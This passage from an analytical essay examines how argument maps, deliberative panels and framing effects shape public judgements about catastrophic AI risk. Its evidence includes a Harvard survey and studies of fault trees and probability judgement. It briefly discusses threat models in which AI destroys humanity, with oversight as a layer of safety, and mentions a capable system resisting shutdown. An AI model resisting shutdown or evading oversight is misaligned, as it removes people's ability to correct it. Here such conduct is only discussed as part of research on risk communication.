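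Betz, who drew the map himself, concludes that argument maps are very helpful in compiling reports of this kind. This conclusion concerns the report's writers more than its readers. He says the effect on policy depends on whether anyone reads the reports, and he recommends talks, videos or an interactive website to involve people more actively. He reports no test of whether officials who used the map understood the dispute better or decided differently from officials who didn't.

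It was also a map for specialists. Rickels and colleagues note that the public had hardly heard of climate engineering at the time, and that most people debating it were academics.

### Citizens and specialists scoring the same options

Deliberative mapping, a British method, includes citizens from the start. Researchers at the University of Sussex, University College London and the Policy Studies Institute developed it with funding from the Wellcome Trust and first applied it to the shortage of donor kidneys, from 2001 to 2003. According to Involve's *Deliberative mapping*, they wanted to solve problems with other participatory methods, such as experts dominating discussion. Citizens and specialists therefore work in two parallel streams, as the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains.

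*Deliberative mapping*, by Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, describes a participatory method for appraising options using several criteria. Participants score each option on each criterion and decide how much weight each criterion deserves. If they are unsure how well an option would work, they can give it both a low and a high score. The results show how far the participants' judgements differ, whereas an ordinary report might give only an average. Despite its name, the method does not produce a diagram of claims and objections.

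An invented example about AI shows why that helps. Dana and Eli are comparing emergency shutdown rules with voluntary safety testing. They agree on every score out of 100, but Dana gives 70% of the weight to preventing disasters and Eli gives it 30%. Each gives the remaining weight to keeping the benefits of AI.

| | Shutdown rules | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Score for preventing disasters | 40 to 80 | 20 to 50 |
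| Score for keeping the benefits of AI | 50 to 60 | 80 to 90 |
| Dana's total | 43 to 74 | 38 to 62 |
| Eli's total | 47 to 66 | 62 to 78 |

Dana's low total for shutdown rules is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43, and the other totals are calculated the same way. Dana leans towards the rules and Eli towards testing. If the organisers averaged the midpoints of their totals, the rules would get 57.5 and testing would get 60, which would make both people seem nearly indifferent between the options.

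The table also shows that Dana and Eli disagree about how much the benefits of AI are worth compared with safety. They have the same expectations about what each policy would do, so another hour with an expert on shutdown procedures may not help them agree. An expert might have helped a great deal if they had used the same weights and different scores. Dana's two ranges also overlap so much that new evidence about the rules could reverse Dana's preference without any change in values.

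A score doesn't show the reasons behind it. Someone who gives shutdown rules 40 out of 100 might doubt that regulators would act in time, or might think that a capable system would resist. A panel could use an argument map for the factual claims and scores for the policies, so that each method makes up for what the other leaves out.

Deliberative mapping has been used for longer than most of the tools in this field. Researchers also used it to compare ways to dispose of Britain's radioactive waste, and Involve lists a 2016 exercise on options for tackling climate change in Norfolk. Burgess and colleagues write mainly about how they developed the method, so their paper better supports the claim that citizens and specialists can appraise the same options than the claim that anyone in government acted on the results. Even after an appraisal is finished, professional and political interests also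 influence decisions on a subject like organ transplants.

### The Society Library and the city councils

The Society Library, a non-profit organisation founded by Jamie Joyce, has the broadest aims of these projects. It collects arguments, claims and evidence from many kinds of media, and tries to represent every point of view it can find on a political or social issue. The Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the gap to the security field* summarises a talk in which Joyce applied the method to AI safety. Staff break arguments down into premises and conclusions, link them, and present them in displays meant to help people gain expertise quickly. Joyce said the hard parts were reconstructing a chain of reasoning from ordinary language and linking premises that mean the same thing in different words. Both problems also arise in the PEEL and AMTAIR systems.

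By June 2023 the library had started on an AI safety map. *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map* (Filmer, 2023) passed on its request for experts to suggest papers, articles, positions and even group chats. Filmer wrote as a fan with no direct connection to the project. This approach suits the AI debate much better than the rules Robert Horn's team used for its wall charts. However, an expert who suggests a source has not checked how the mapper used it. Neither Filmer's notice nor the summary of Joyce's talk describes a finished AI map, a public body that asked for one, or a test of its effect on readers.

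A database of every detectable argument may also be too large. It could be an excellent source for someone writing a briefing, but assembly members could not read it in a weekend. Someone would have to choose 20 claims from it, and would then be doing the mapper's job.

In *Argument Mapping in Public Consultation*, Spada, Ryan and colleagues worked with English city councils to apply computer tools for finding and mapping arguments to consultations the councils were already running. They recorded how people behaved and interviewed those involved to see whether the tools affected transparency, learning, inclusion, deliberation and the decisions themselves. The abstract doesn't give results. The list of outcomes is still useful for evaluating maps because it includes learning as well as decisions, and a council could learn a lot from a map without changing its decision.

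### How panels on AI have heard from experts

No known mini-public on AI from 2023 to 2026 gave its members an argument map or a crux map of catastrophic risk. Many had no reason to, because they were about other subjects. In 2023, Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Pol.is, the platform that the Scholio team also used. The same year, Meta held a forum on how chatbots should behave, using Deliberative Polling. In this method, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions a panel of experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Another Deliberative Poll, on AI in the public sector, covered refugee resettlement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole.

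Those are all reasonable topics, but people can discuss them without explaining why one expert expects a catastrophe and another doesn't. DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, makes a related criticism of the exercises run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. It objects that the companies set the agenda, often exclude important questions, and treat the public's answers as only advisory. When a company asks people how its chatbot should talk, it assumes that it will keep building chatbots.

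The formats also differ in how they show disagreement. On Pol.is, an organiser can see that one group supports a rule and another opposes it, but the votes don't show which premise divides them. In a Deliberative Poll, the briefing gives arguments on both sides and the experts answer questions in front of everyone. Participants hear more reasons, but they have to work out for themselves which ones conflict.

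Three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, show how the usual format works. The 47 jurors first heard an introduction to energy and climate change that was meant to be impartial. In two further sessions, one witness spoke for wind power or wind farms and another spoke against, in an order decided by a coin toss. The jurors wrote questions in small groups and put them to the witnesses. Between the two days of each jury, witnesses answered the remaining questions in writing. Despite the organisers' care, some jurors still showed frustration in their questions at the conflicting information.

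Members of a panel on AI risk would probably feel the same frustration. If Ana and Ben took turns arguing for and against the danger, members might well conclude that the two disagree about everything. A page with their three figures would prevent that misunderstanding, and they could correct the page in their written answers between sessions.

People can discuss catastrophic risk without a map. In a conversation published as Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one participant says that a risk of 2% or 5% is still big and that nobody should run it. Another agrees but objects that nobody can evaluate the risk in clear terms, and a third sees many people nodding. The first speaker is making a sensible value judgement, while the second is questioning where the number comes from. A group could nod at both remarks without noticing that the second makes it hard to say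 what risk the first is about.

### The Harvard audience

The 2026 event at Harvard is an example of presenting the case for AI risk without a map. On March 11, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from academics and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares also ran the audience survey and wrote the paper about it, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

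About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both questionnaires and could have their answers matched. In each, they chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

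The change in the median makes the shift sound bigger than it was. Moving up one range in the middle of the scale counts as 20 percentage points, and a median can cross a boundary when only a few people change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The newcomers moved most.

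| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The groups started with similar estimates, so the gradient appeared during the evening. People who knew the subject may have already heard the arguments and allowed for them. They may also have been better able to use Kestin's counterarguments, as the study suggests, but the fall among self-described experts is based on only two people. The study asked about familiarity only after the event, and an evening of unfamiliar arguments could have led people to rate their prior knowledge lower than they would have on arrival.

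The same people answered both times, about an hour apart, so neither a change in the audience nor months of alarming news can explain the shift. The evening itself very probably caused most of it, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much came from the arguments. Some people may have reported a higher risk because a confident speaker had just argued for one. According to the study, anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time. Randomly assigning people to hear Soares, hear a skeptic, or read the arguments on paper would have separated some of these effects.

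Even with random assignment, the audience would have been self-selected, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. An assembly chosen by lot would include people who had never thought about the subject and people who thought it was silly, and either group might react quite differently. Those who stayed for the second questionnaire may also have liked the event more than those who left.

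The audience's confidence rose along with its risk estimates. The share who felt very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%, and the increase was largest among people who had previously heard only a little about the topic. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity and genuine updating. That may be right, but a one-sided or mistaken speech can also make newcomers feel that they understand the topic.

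A higher estimate isn't evidence that a listener understood the argument either. One listener might go from 50% to 70% after seeing why a capable system would resist being turned off. Another might go from 50% to 70% because Soares seemed clever and worried, and a third might understand every argument and stay at 50%. A survey that recorded only probabilities would also have suggested that the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptical and concerned forecasters learned almost nothing from each other.

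The Harvard discussion contained good material for testing understanding. Kestin asked whether large language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values. A listener who had followed the argument should be able to explain that this is an objection to the premise that some systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and why someone might reply that a system can interpret human values well without adopting them as its goals. Organisers could ask listeners to explain both points in writing at the end of an evening, and score the answers without knowing whether each listener had become more or less worried.

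## How the mapper's choices shape what readers conclude

Soares chose the arguments his Harvard audience heard, and Kestin chose the objections. A mapper likewise chooses which arguments and objections readers see, and readers who understand every box may still be misled by what the map omits. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, using diagrams and lists about cars, illnesses and travel rather than AI.

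### A diagram with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with specific faults listed under each, and a seventh branch for all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch of their tree.

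| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First shortened tree (29) | Second shortened tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
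| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Ignition systems still fail when their branch is left off the tree, so that branch's share should have moved to "all other problems", but very little of it did. Students who saw the first shortened tree spread most of the missing share over the remaining branches, and their estimate for the battery rose from about a quarter of all failures to more than two fifths. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures in general to be less likely.

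The instructions had warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, so a similar note at the bottom of an AI risk map may have little effect.

Slovic and his co-authors repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those with the first shortened tree gave 21.5% to "all other problems", whereas the answers of mechanics with the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

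Because the correct answers come from other people's estimates, not from records of breakdowns, the experiment shows that the diagram changed the answers but not which diagram led to better ones. A full tree might make people exaggerate rare faults.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why readers underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, readers may be unsure whether a cause belongs under a visible branch or under "all other problems", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The results supported the first two explanations but not the third, so telling readers to be suspicious of the mapper would probably not help much. Clearer branch titles might help, as might asking people to list causes themselves before they see the tree.

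### Splitting a possibility into parts

A mapper also decides how finely to divide the material that stays on the map. Slovic and colleagues found that adding detail within a branch made little difference, but that people judged the same set of faults to cause about 30% more failures when it was shown as two branches instead of one.

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers the explanation that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In this account, listing the parts of an event raises its judged probability because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more prominent. Listing the parts of the alternative also changes the event's judged probability, by lowering it.

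Doctors show the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received an average of 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Those three and "none of the above" should also have added up to 50%, because together they covered the same possibilities, but they came to 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was given a 31% chance by the first group and 16% by the second.

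The effect can be large when people consider one possibility at a time. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, yet the average estimates added up to 164%.

Lists can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended the scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, though both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. A citizens' panel might likewise recommend stricter rules after reading about five routes to catastrophe than after reading about one, without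 learning anything new about how likely a catastrophe is.

A reassuring presentation could even backfire for this reason. Slovic and his co-authors imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by listing every way radioactive material might escape and explaining why each is improbable. The audience might leave thinking they had never realised so much could go wrong. Slovic and his co-authors offer this only as a possibility, but the same could happen with the AI Impacts list, since a reader might count its ten overlapping arguments as ten separate dangers.

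Splitting doesn't always raise the estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered it. People judge death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease", perhaps because the listed examples draw attention away from more common causes such as cancer. A map that illustrated "AI causes a catastrophe" with a paperclip factory and a rogue chess computer could make the whole category seem silly.

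The variety of the examples matters too. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked some participants how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city. For other participants, the named cities were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Across four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples generally led to higher estimates. If this carries over to AI, readers should judge an AI catastrophe more likely when the examples are "a rogue system, an engineered pathogen or a war between automated armies" than when they are three kinds of rogue system, even if both lists end with "or any other AI catastrophe".

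Related experiments study partition dependence, the tendency of people's estimates to shift with how a question divides up the possibilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of a 2003 study, was mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original and some did not reappear. Mappers can expect how they divide a question to influence readers, but they can't predict by how much, or always in which direction.

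### Chains of steps and layers of safety

The arrangement of the boxes matters most when readers have no firm opinion about their contents. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question may well say 50%. The AMTAIR software also assigns 50% when a text gives no indication of the probability, and the reset button on the 2026 map of the doom debate sets every value to 50%. When every value is 50%, the resulting chance of catastrophe depends entirely on how the boxes are arranged.

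| Layout, with 50% in every box | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires six steps, all of which must happen | 1.6% |
| Survival requires any one of four safeguards to hold | 6.25% |
| The 2026 map of the doom debate | 50% |
| Survival requires four things, all of which must go right | 93.75% |

All four layouts are logically sound, and a careful reader would give different probabilities in each. But few newcomers would notice that 50% is a cautious answer on one map and an extreme one on another.

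One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's study used both layouts without drawing a map. When summarising the skeptics, the participant called extinction conjunctive, meaning that many things must all happen for it to occur, but when arguing for concern, the participant called *avoiding* extinction conjunctive. Both descriptions can be true, because a machine takeover has many steps and a safe century also requires many people to avoid many mistakes.

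Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. These three philosophers consider a two-premise argument, which says that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways for each to fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
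- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story is a layer of safety, and humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The chance of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each estimated as if the earlier layers had already failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 6.25%, and if every layer has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Someone who is more optimistic about alignment might give the four stories success rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which leaves a 21.6% chance of destruction.

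Mathematically, this is still a chain of steps to catastrophe, since each failure is a step, but it changes who has to defend a claim. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that their approach puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising accounts of how it won't. A skeptic can answer Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI by finding one weak step, but to answer the four stories, they have to make at least one of them convincing. A prediction that oversight will work for thousands of years is as speculative as a prediction that it will fail. A panel that saw only one of these maps would see only one side asked to prove its case.

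It is less clear that renaming a box from "oversight fails" to "oversight works" would change anyone's probability estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that a patient would survive a hospital stay and another for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report some pairs of opposites whose estimated probabilities added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less.

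The number of boxes has a more obvious effect. If a mapper combined the two plateau stories into one, a reader who gave each remaining layer a 50% chance of failing would estimate the risk at 12.5% instead of 6.25%. With a fifth layer for "other survival stories", the estimate would be about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues mention this fifth option but leave it as an exercise for the reader. They describe some candidates, such as several hostile AI systems kept in check by permanent conflict with one another, though they would class that as a limiting case of oversight. Students who saw a shortened fault tree gave too little weight to the missing causes. Readers of this map might similarly underweight missing ways of surviving and become too pessimistic.

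The model also depends on readers remembering that each probability assumes the earlier layers have failed. Engineers call it a "common-mode failure" when one cause disables several safety systems meant to back one another up. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. A race between countries might similarly damage the four layers of AI safety by making a ban impossible, cutting alignment research short and discouraging oversight. If each layer, considered separately, has a 50% chance of failing, but anything that defeats one defeats them all, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. That is eight times the 6.25% a reader would get by multiplying the four probabilities.

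The choice of which outcome to compare can change how large a disagreement looks. Cappelen and colleagues consider a pessimist who gives every layer a 10% chance of success and a strong optimist who gives every layer 90%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 65.61% and the optimist's is 0.01%, a ratio of 6,561. Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, so the optimist thinks survival is only about three times as likely. A journalist could truthfully report either ratio as the difference between the two experts, provided the report says which outcome it compares. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give 6,561 as the ratio for survival.

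### The question at the top

Every branch of a map has to bear on the root question, so people who think it is the wrong question have nowhere to put their main point. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for instance, wants attention on known problems with AI, such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. That view doesn't imply that the chance of an existential catastrophe is high or low. If a mapper starts from "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe this century?", the map either omits the view or shows it as a weak objection to a claim its holders were not discussing.

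One solution is to map the complaint separately, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* does this under the name of the Distraction Argument. In its reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
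- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future developments.

The second premise is that if warnings about extinction have these effects, they distract from the real harms that AI causes today. The paper then questions the first effect, because it finds no evidence that the warnings caused the steep rise in investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. More investment also needn't distract from present harms, since it could pay for work on them too.

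These are fair objections to a causal claim. But someone could accept all of them and still want the government to deal first with harms that are already happening, because they think people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help than people who may suffer later. The reconstruction leaves out this value premise. By choosing causal premises, the mapper has turned a dispute about priorities into one that data on investment can help settle.

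The paper states that it is less concerned with interpreting others' writing accurately than with arguing clearly, and that it doesn't attribute the premises to any particular person. This is a reasonable way to test an argument, but it would poorly prepare a panel to question someone who holds the view, because the witness might not recognise the paper's version of it.

Definitions can exclude people too. *Examining Popular Arguments* treats existential risk mainly as the risk of extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. But on their map, humanity survives if AI systems hold political control and leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might call that outcome the catastrophe, and could enter a very low number on the map while being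 extremely worried.

A broader root question, such as which harms from AI the government should act on, would make room for all these people. The map would also be larger, with less detail on each dispute, so a panel interested mainly in extinction might learn less from it.

### Whose arguments appear

The choice of speakers can determine what the crux seems to be. Ana and Ben disagree mainly about whether people can stop a misbehaving system, but an organiser could have invited Fay instead of Ben. Fay accepts Ana's 80% for unintended goals and 40% for the failure to stop the systems, but thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone builds very capable systems this century. Fay's total is 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 0.6%, the same as Ben's. But Fay and Ana disagree only about how far the technology will advance, so a morning on shutdown procedures wouldn't address their disagreement.

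Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics resembled Ben in expecting very capable AI this century. The institute recruited the skeptics from its own tournament and the concerned group partly through its funder, looking for people at opposite ends of the range of opinion. That was a sensible way to study a large disagreement, but it leaves out most people in between. A page with a column for each group would wrongly suggest that everyone belongs to one of them. It would also leave out anyone unwilling to express their views as forecasts.

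Koçak and colleagues relied on one podcast host's choice of guests, and they searched for cruxes by pairing optimists with pessimists, which left out neutral conclusions. A guest who found both sides' arguments inconclusive might have been useful to a panel.

*Examining Popular Arguments* reports that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint about the public debate, objecting that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of technology executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI. The paper replies that the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk was also signed by academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society. The signatories do have a wide range of occupations, but they all agreed with the statement, so the list is not evidence of a wide range of opinions.

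A mapper can also be a participant in the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments* has seven authors, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. That affiliation is a reason to ask a critic such as Kaltheuner whether the paper's reconstruction is fair before a panel uses it, but not a reason to reject the analysis, which readers can check for themselves.

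### Labels, starting values and the demand for a number

Small changes in wording can have large effects on people's numerical estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on how deadly people think various illnesses are. People asked how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average answer of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 in every 100,000. The actual figure was about 1 in 100,000. The form of the question changed the estimate by a factor of about 60, so two websites that word a question about AI differently may not produce comparable answers.

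The timeframe label on the 2026 map needs particular care. Slovic and his co-authors point out that seat belts seem hardly worth wearing when the chance of dying on a car trip is 1 in 3.5 million, but over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance is about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts. Similarly, a steady AI risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 3% over thirty years and 63% over a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which helps to explain why they think oversight is so unlikely to succeed. Safety measures would have to work repeatedly over that period, and even a tiny chance of failure each time would add up. Someone who is skeptical about AI risk in the next thirty years could still accept that argument.

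Preset worldviews raise a different problem, called anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see. In one experiment, Lichtenstein, Slovic and others asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. One group first learned that motor accidents kill about 50,000, and another learned that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five. A visitor to the 2026 map who loads a famous person's estimates and then adjusts them may end up closer to that person's view than someone who starts with empty boxes. Starting every box at 50% could have a similar effect.

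The ambiguous line thickness on the 2026 map is easier to fix. The site could use thickness for likelihood and colour for danger, or print the probability as a number on each line.

Any probability tree requires people to state their views as probabilities. Some critics of AI risk forecasts think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, because nothing like the event has happened before and no theory predicts it. They cannot express that view in the tree. If they enter 1%, the site counts them as believing the risk is 1%, and if they enter nothing, it leaves them out of the comparison.

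Their argument was used earlier in the dispute over nuclear power. In 1976 the physicist John Holdren rejected official estimates that put the chance of a serious reactor accident between one in ten thousand and one in a billion per reactor per year. The systems were so complex, he argued, that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis made such tiny estimates meaningless. For example, suppose a model puts a risk at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, fifty times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the guess about whether the model is wrong.

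Holdren used this reasoning against people who said a technology was safe, while critics of AI forecasts use it mostly against people who say a technology is dangerous. It applies to both, because if nobody can justify a risk estimate of 20%, nobody can justify one of 0.1% either, and a government still has to decide what to do. An argument map can include this view as an objection to the step from a forecast to a policy, but a probability tree cannot represent it.

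Letting people enter ranges, as the 2026 map does, is better than asking for single numbers, but people often make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and his co-authors report that when people give a range meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the true value falls outside it between 20% and 50% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. When seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse, each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of being right, and none of the ranges contained the actual height.

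### Whether a map can be neutral

Gregor Betz, who drew the climate engineering map with Sebastian Cacean, argues that a map can report arguments without endorsing them. The map shows how a claim such as "the technology should be ready for use" relates to other claims, without asserting it. Anyone who accepts certain premises can then see what else they have to accept or reject. Two people with opposite opinions about climate engineering could agree that a map is correct, just as they could agree on the minutes of a meeting.

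The usual reply is that choosing what to include is already a judgement, and the experiments support it. Each branch of the shortened fault trees was a real cause of starting failure, and the Stanford doctors' short list contained nothing false. Neither included any claim that the missing items were unimportant. Both still changed what people concluded, so a map can contain only neutral statements and still push its readers towards one answer.

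Someone who agrees with Betz could answer that every presentation of a dispute is selective, including speeches, newspaper articles and briefings. At least a map puts the selection on a single page, where a critic can point to what is missing. Nobody in the Harvard audience could have done that so easily with a 13-minute talk. This is a good reason to prefer maps to speeches, but a much weaker reason to trust a particular map, since the mechanics show that even experts often don't notice omissions.

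Mappers can also choose what to include by published rules instead of by taste, as Robert Horn's team did, so that critics can see which rule led to a choice they dislike. But published rules can still have biased effects, and Horn's would exclude much of the debate about AI risk. Mappers can also select without meaning to. Slovic and his co-authors warn that people may unknowingly manipulate their own perceptions through casual decisions about how to organise what they know. A mapper who spends months with one arrangement of a dispute is probably more exposed to this than any reader.

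### Checking a map for framing

Redelmeier and colleagues say there is no simple way to eliminate the effect of splitting, but they suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For an AI map, that means a mapper who splits catastrophe into five routes should also split survival into its main routes, instead of leaving it as one box labeled "none of these happens". This takes little extra work, although someone has to decide which survival stories deserve a box.

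The most useful addition to a map may be a list of the claims that the mapper considered but left out, with a short reason for each. Cottier and Shah kept some connections off their diagram because it was already cluttered, and such a list would have let readers distinguish those from connections they had rejected. The list can be short, because Slovic and his co-authors found that mentioning a branch was enough for people to judge quite accurately how important it would look in full detail. One line on "governments use AI to entrench their own power" might therefore convey much of the importance that a whole branch would. The mapper has to choose the examples fairly, though, because unusual or weak ones could make the omitted material seem less important than it would with no list.

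Organisers can also ask each side to check the map. Experts commented on a draft of the climate engineering map, but omissions are hard to see when reading a draft. It would be better to ask Ana and Ben separately for the five claims that matter most to them before showing them the map. The mapper would then add any listed claim that the map lacks, or explain its absence. Ana and Ben could each then confirm that the map states their view in words they would use.

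The same order suits members of a panel. Users of the Deliberatorium could add their own posts and reject a moderator's changes, which protects against a mapper who misunderstands them. It protects less against one who frames the question badly, because people who receive a map first will tend to add branches to it. A facilitator could spend the first hour collecting members' own worries about AI, then bring out the prepared map with blank boxes and let them change the root question.

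A further step would be to give members two maps of the same dispute, one by a team that skeptics chose and one by a team that concerned researchers chose. The car experiment illustrates the benefit, since the two shortened trees had no named branch in common and together contained all six. Real rival maps won't divide the subject so neatly. If everyone on both teams forecasts AI for a living, both maps may leave out present harms. A third map by people who reject the question would address that, but most members won't read that much. A facilitator could reduce the reading by presenting only the places where the maps differ.

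One test of reliability is whether mappers working independently agree. Meyer's two analysts almost entirely agreed on the structure of a paper about AI risk, which is encouraging, but because both were mapping the same paper, they didn't have to choose the question, the sources or the speakers. Framing enters mostly through those choices. A harder test would give two teams only the topic and compare the root questions, main branches and cruxes they produced. Large differences would show the organiser that the map depended heavily on who made it. Even if the results were similar, the teams might share a blind spot.

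None of these checks measures the effect on readers, but an organiser can measure it in a pilot. Half the volunteers would estimate the risk from a chain of steps to catastrophe and half from the four survival stories, with the same background facts in both versions. If the average estimates were far apart, say 5% and 30%, members of the real panel should see both layouts and both results before anyone asks them for an estimate.
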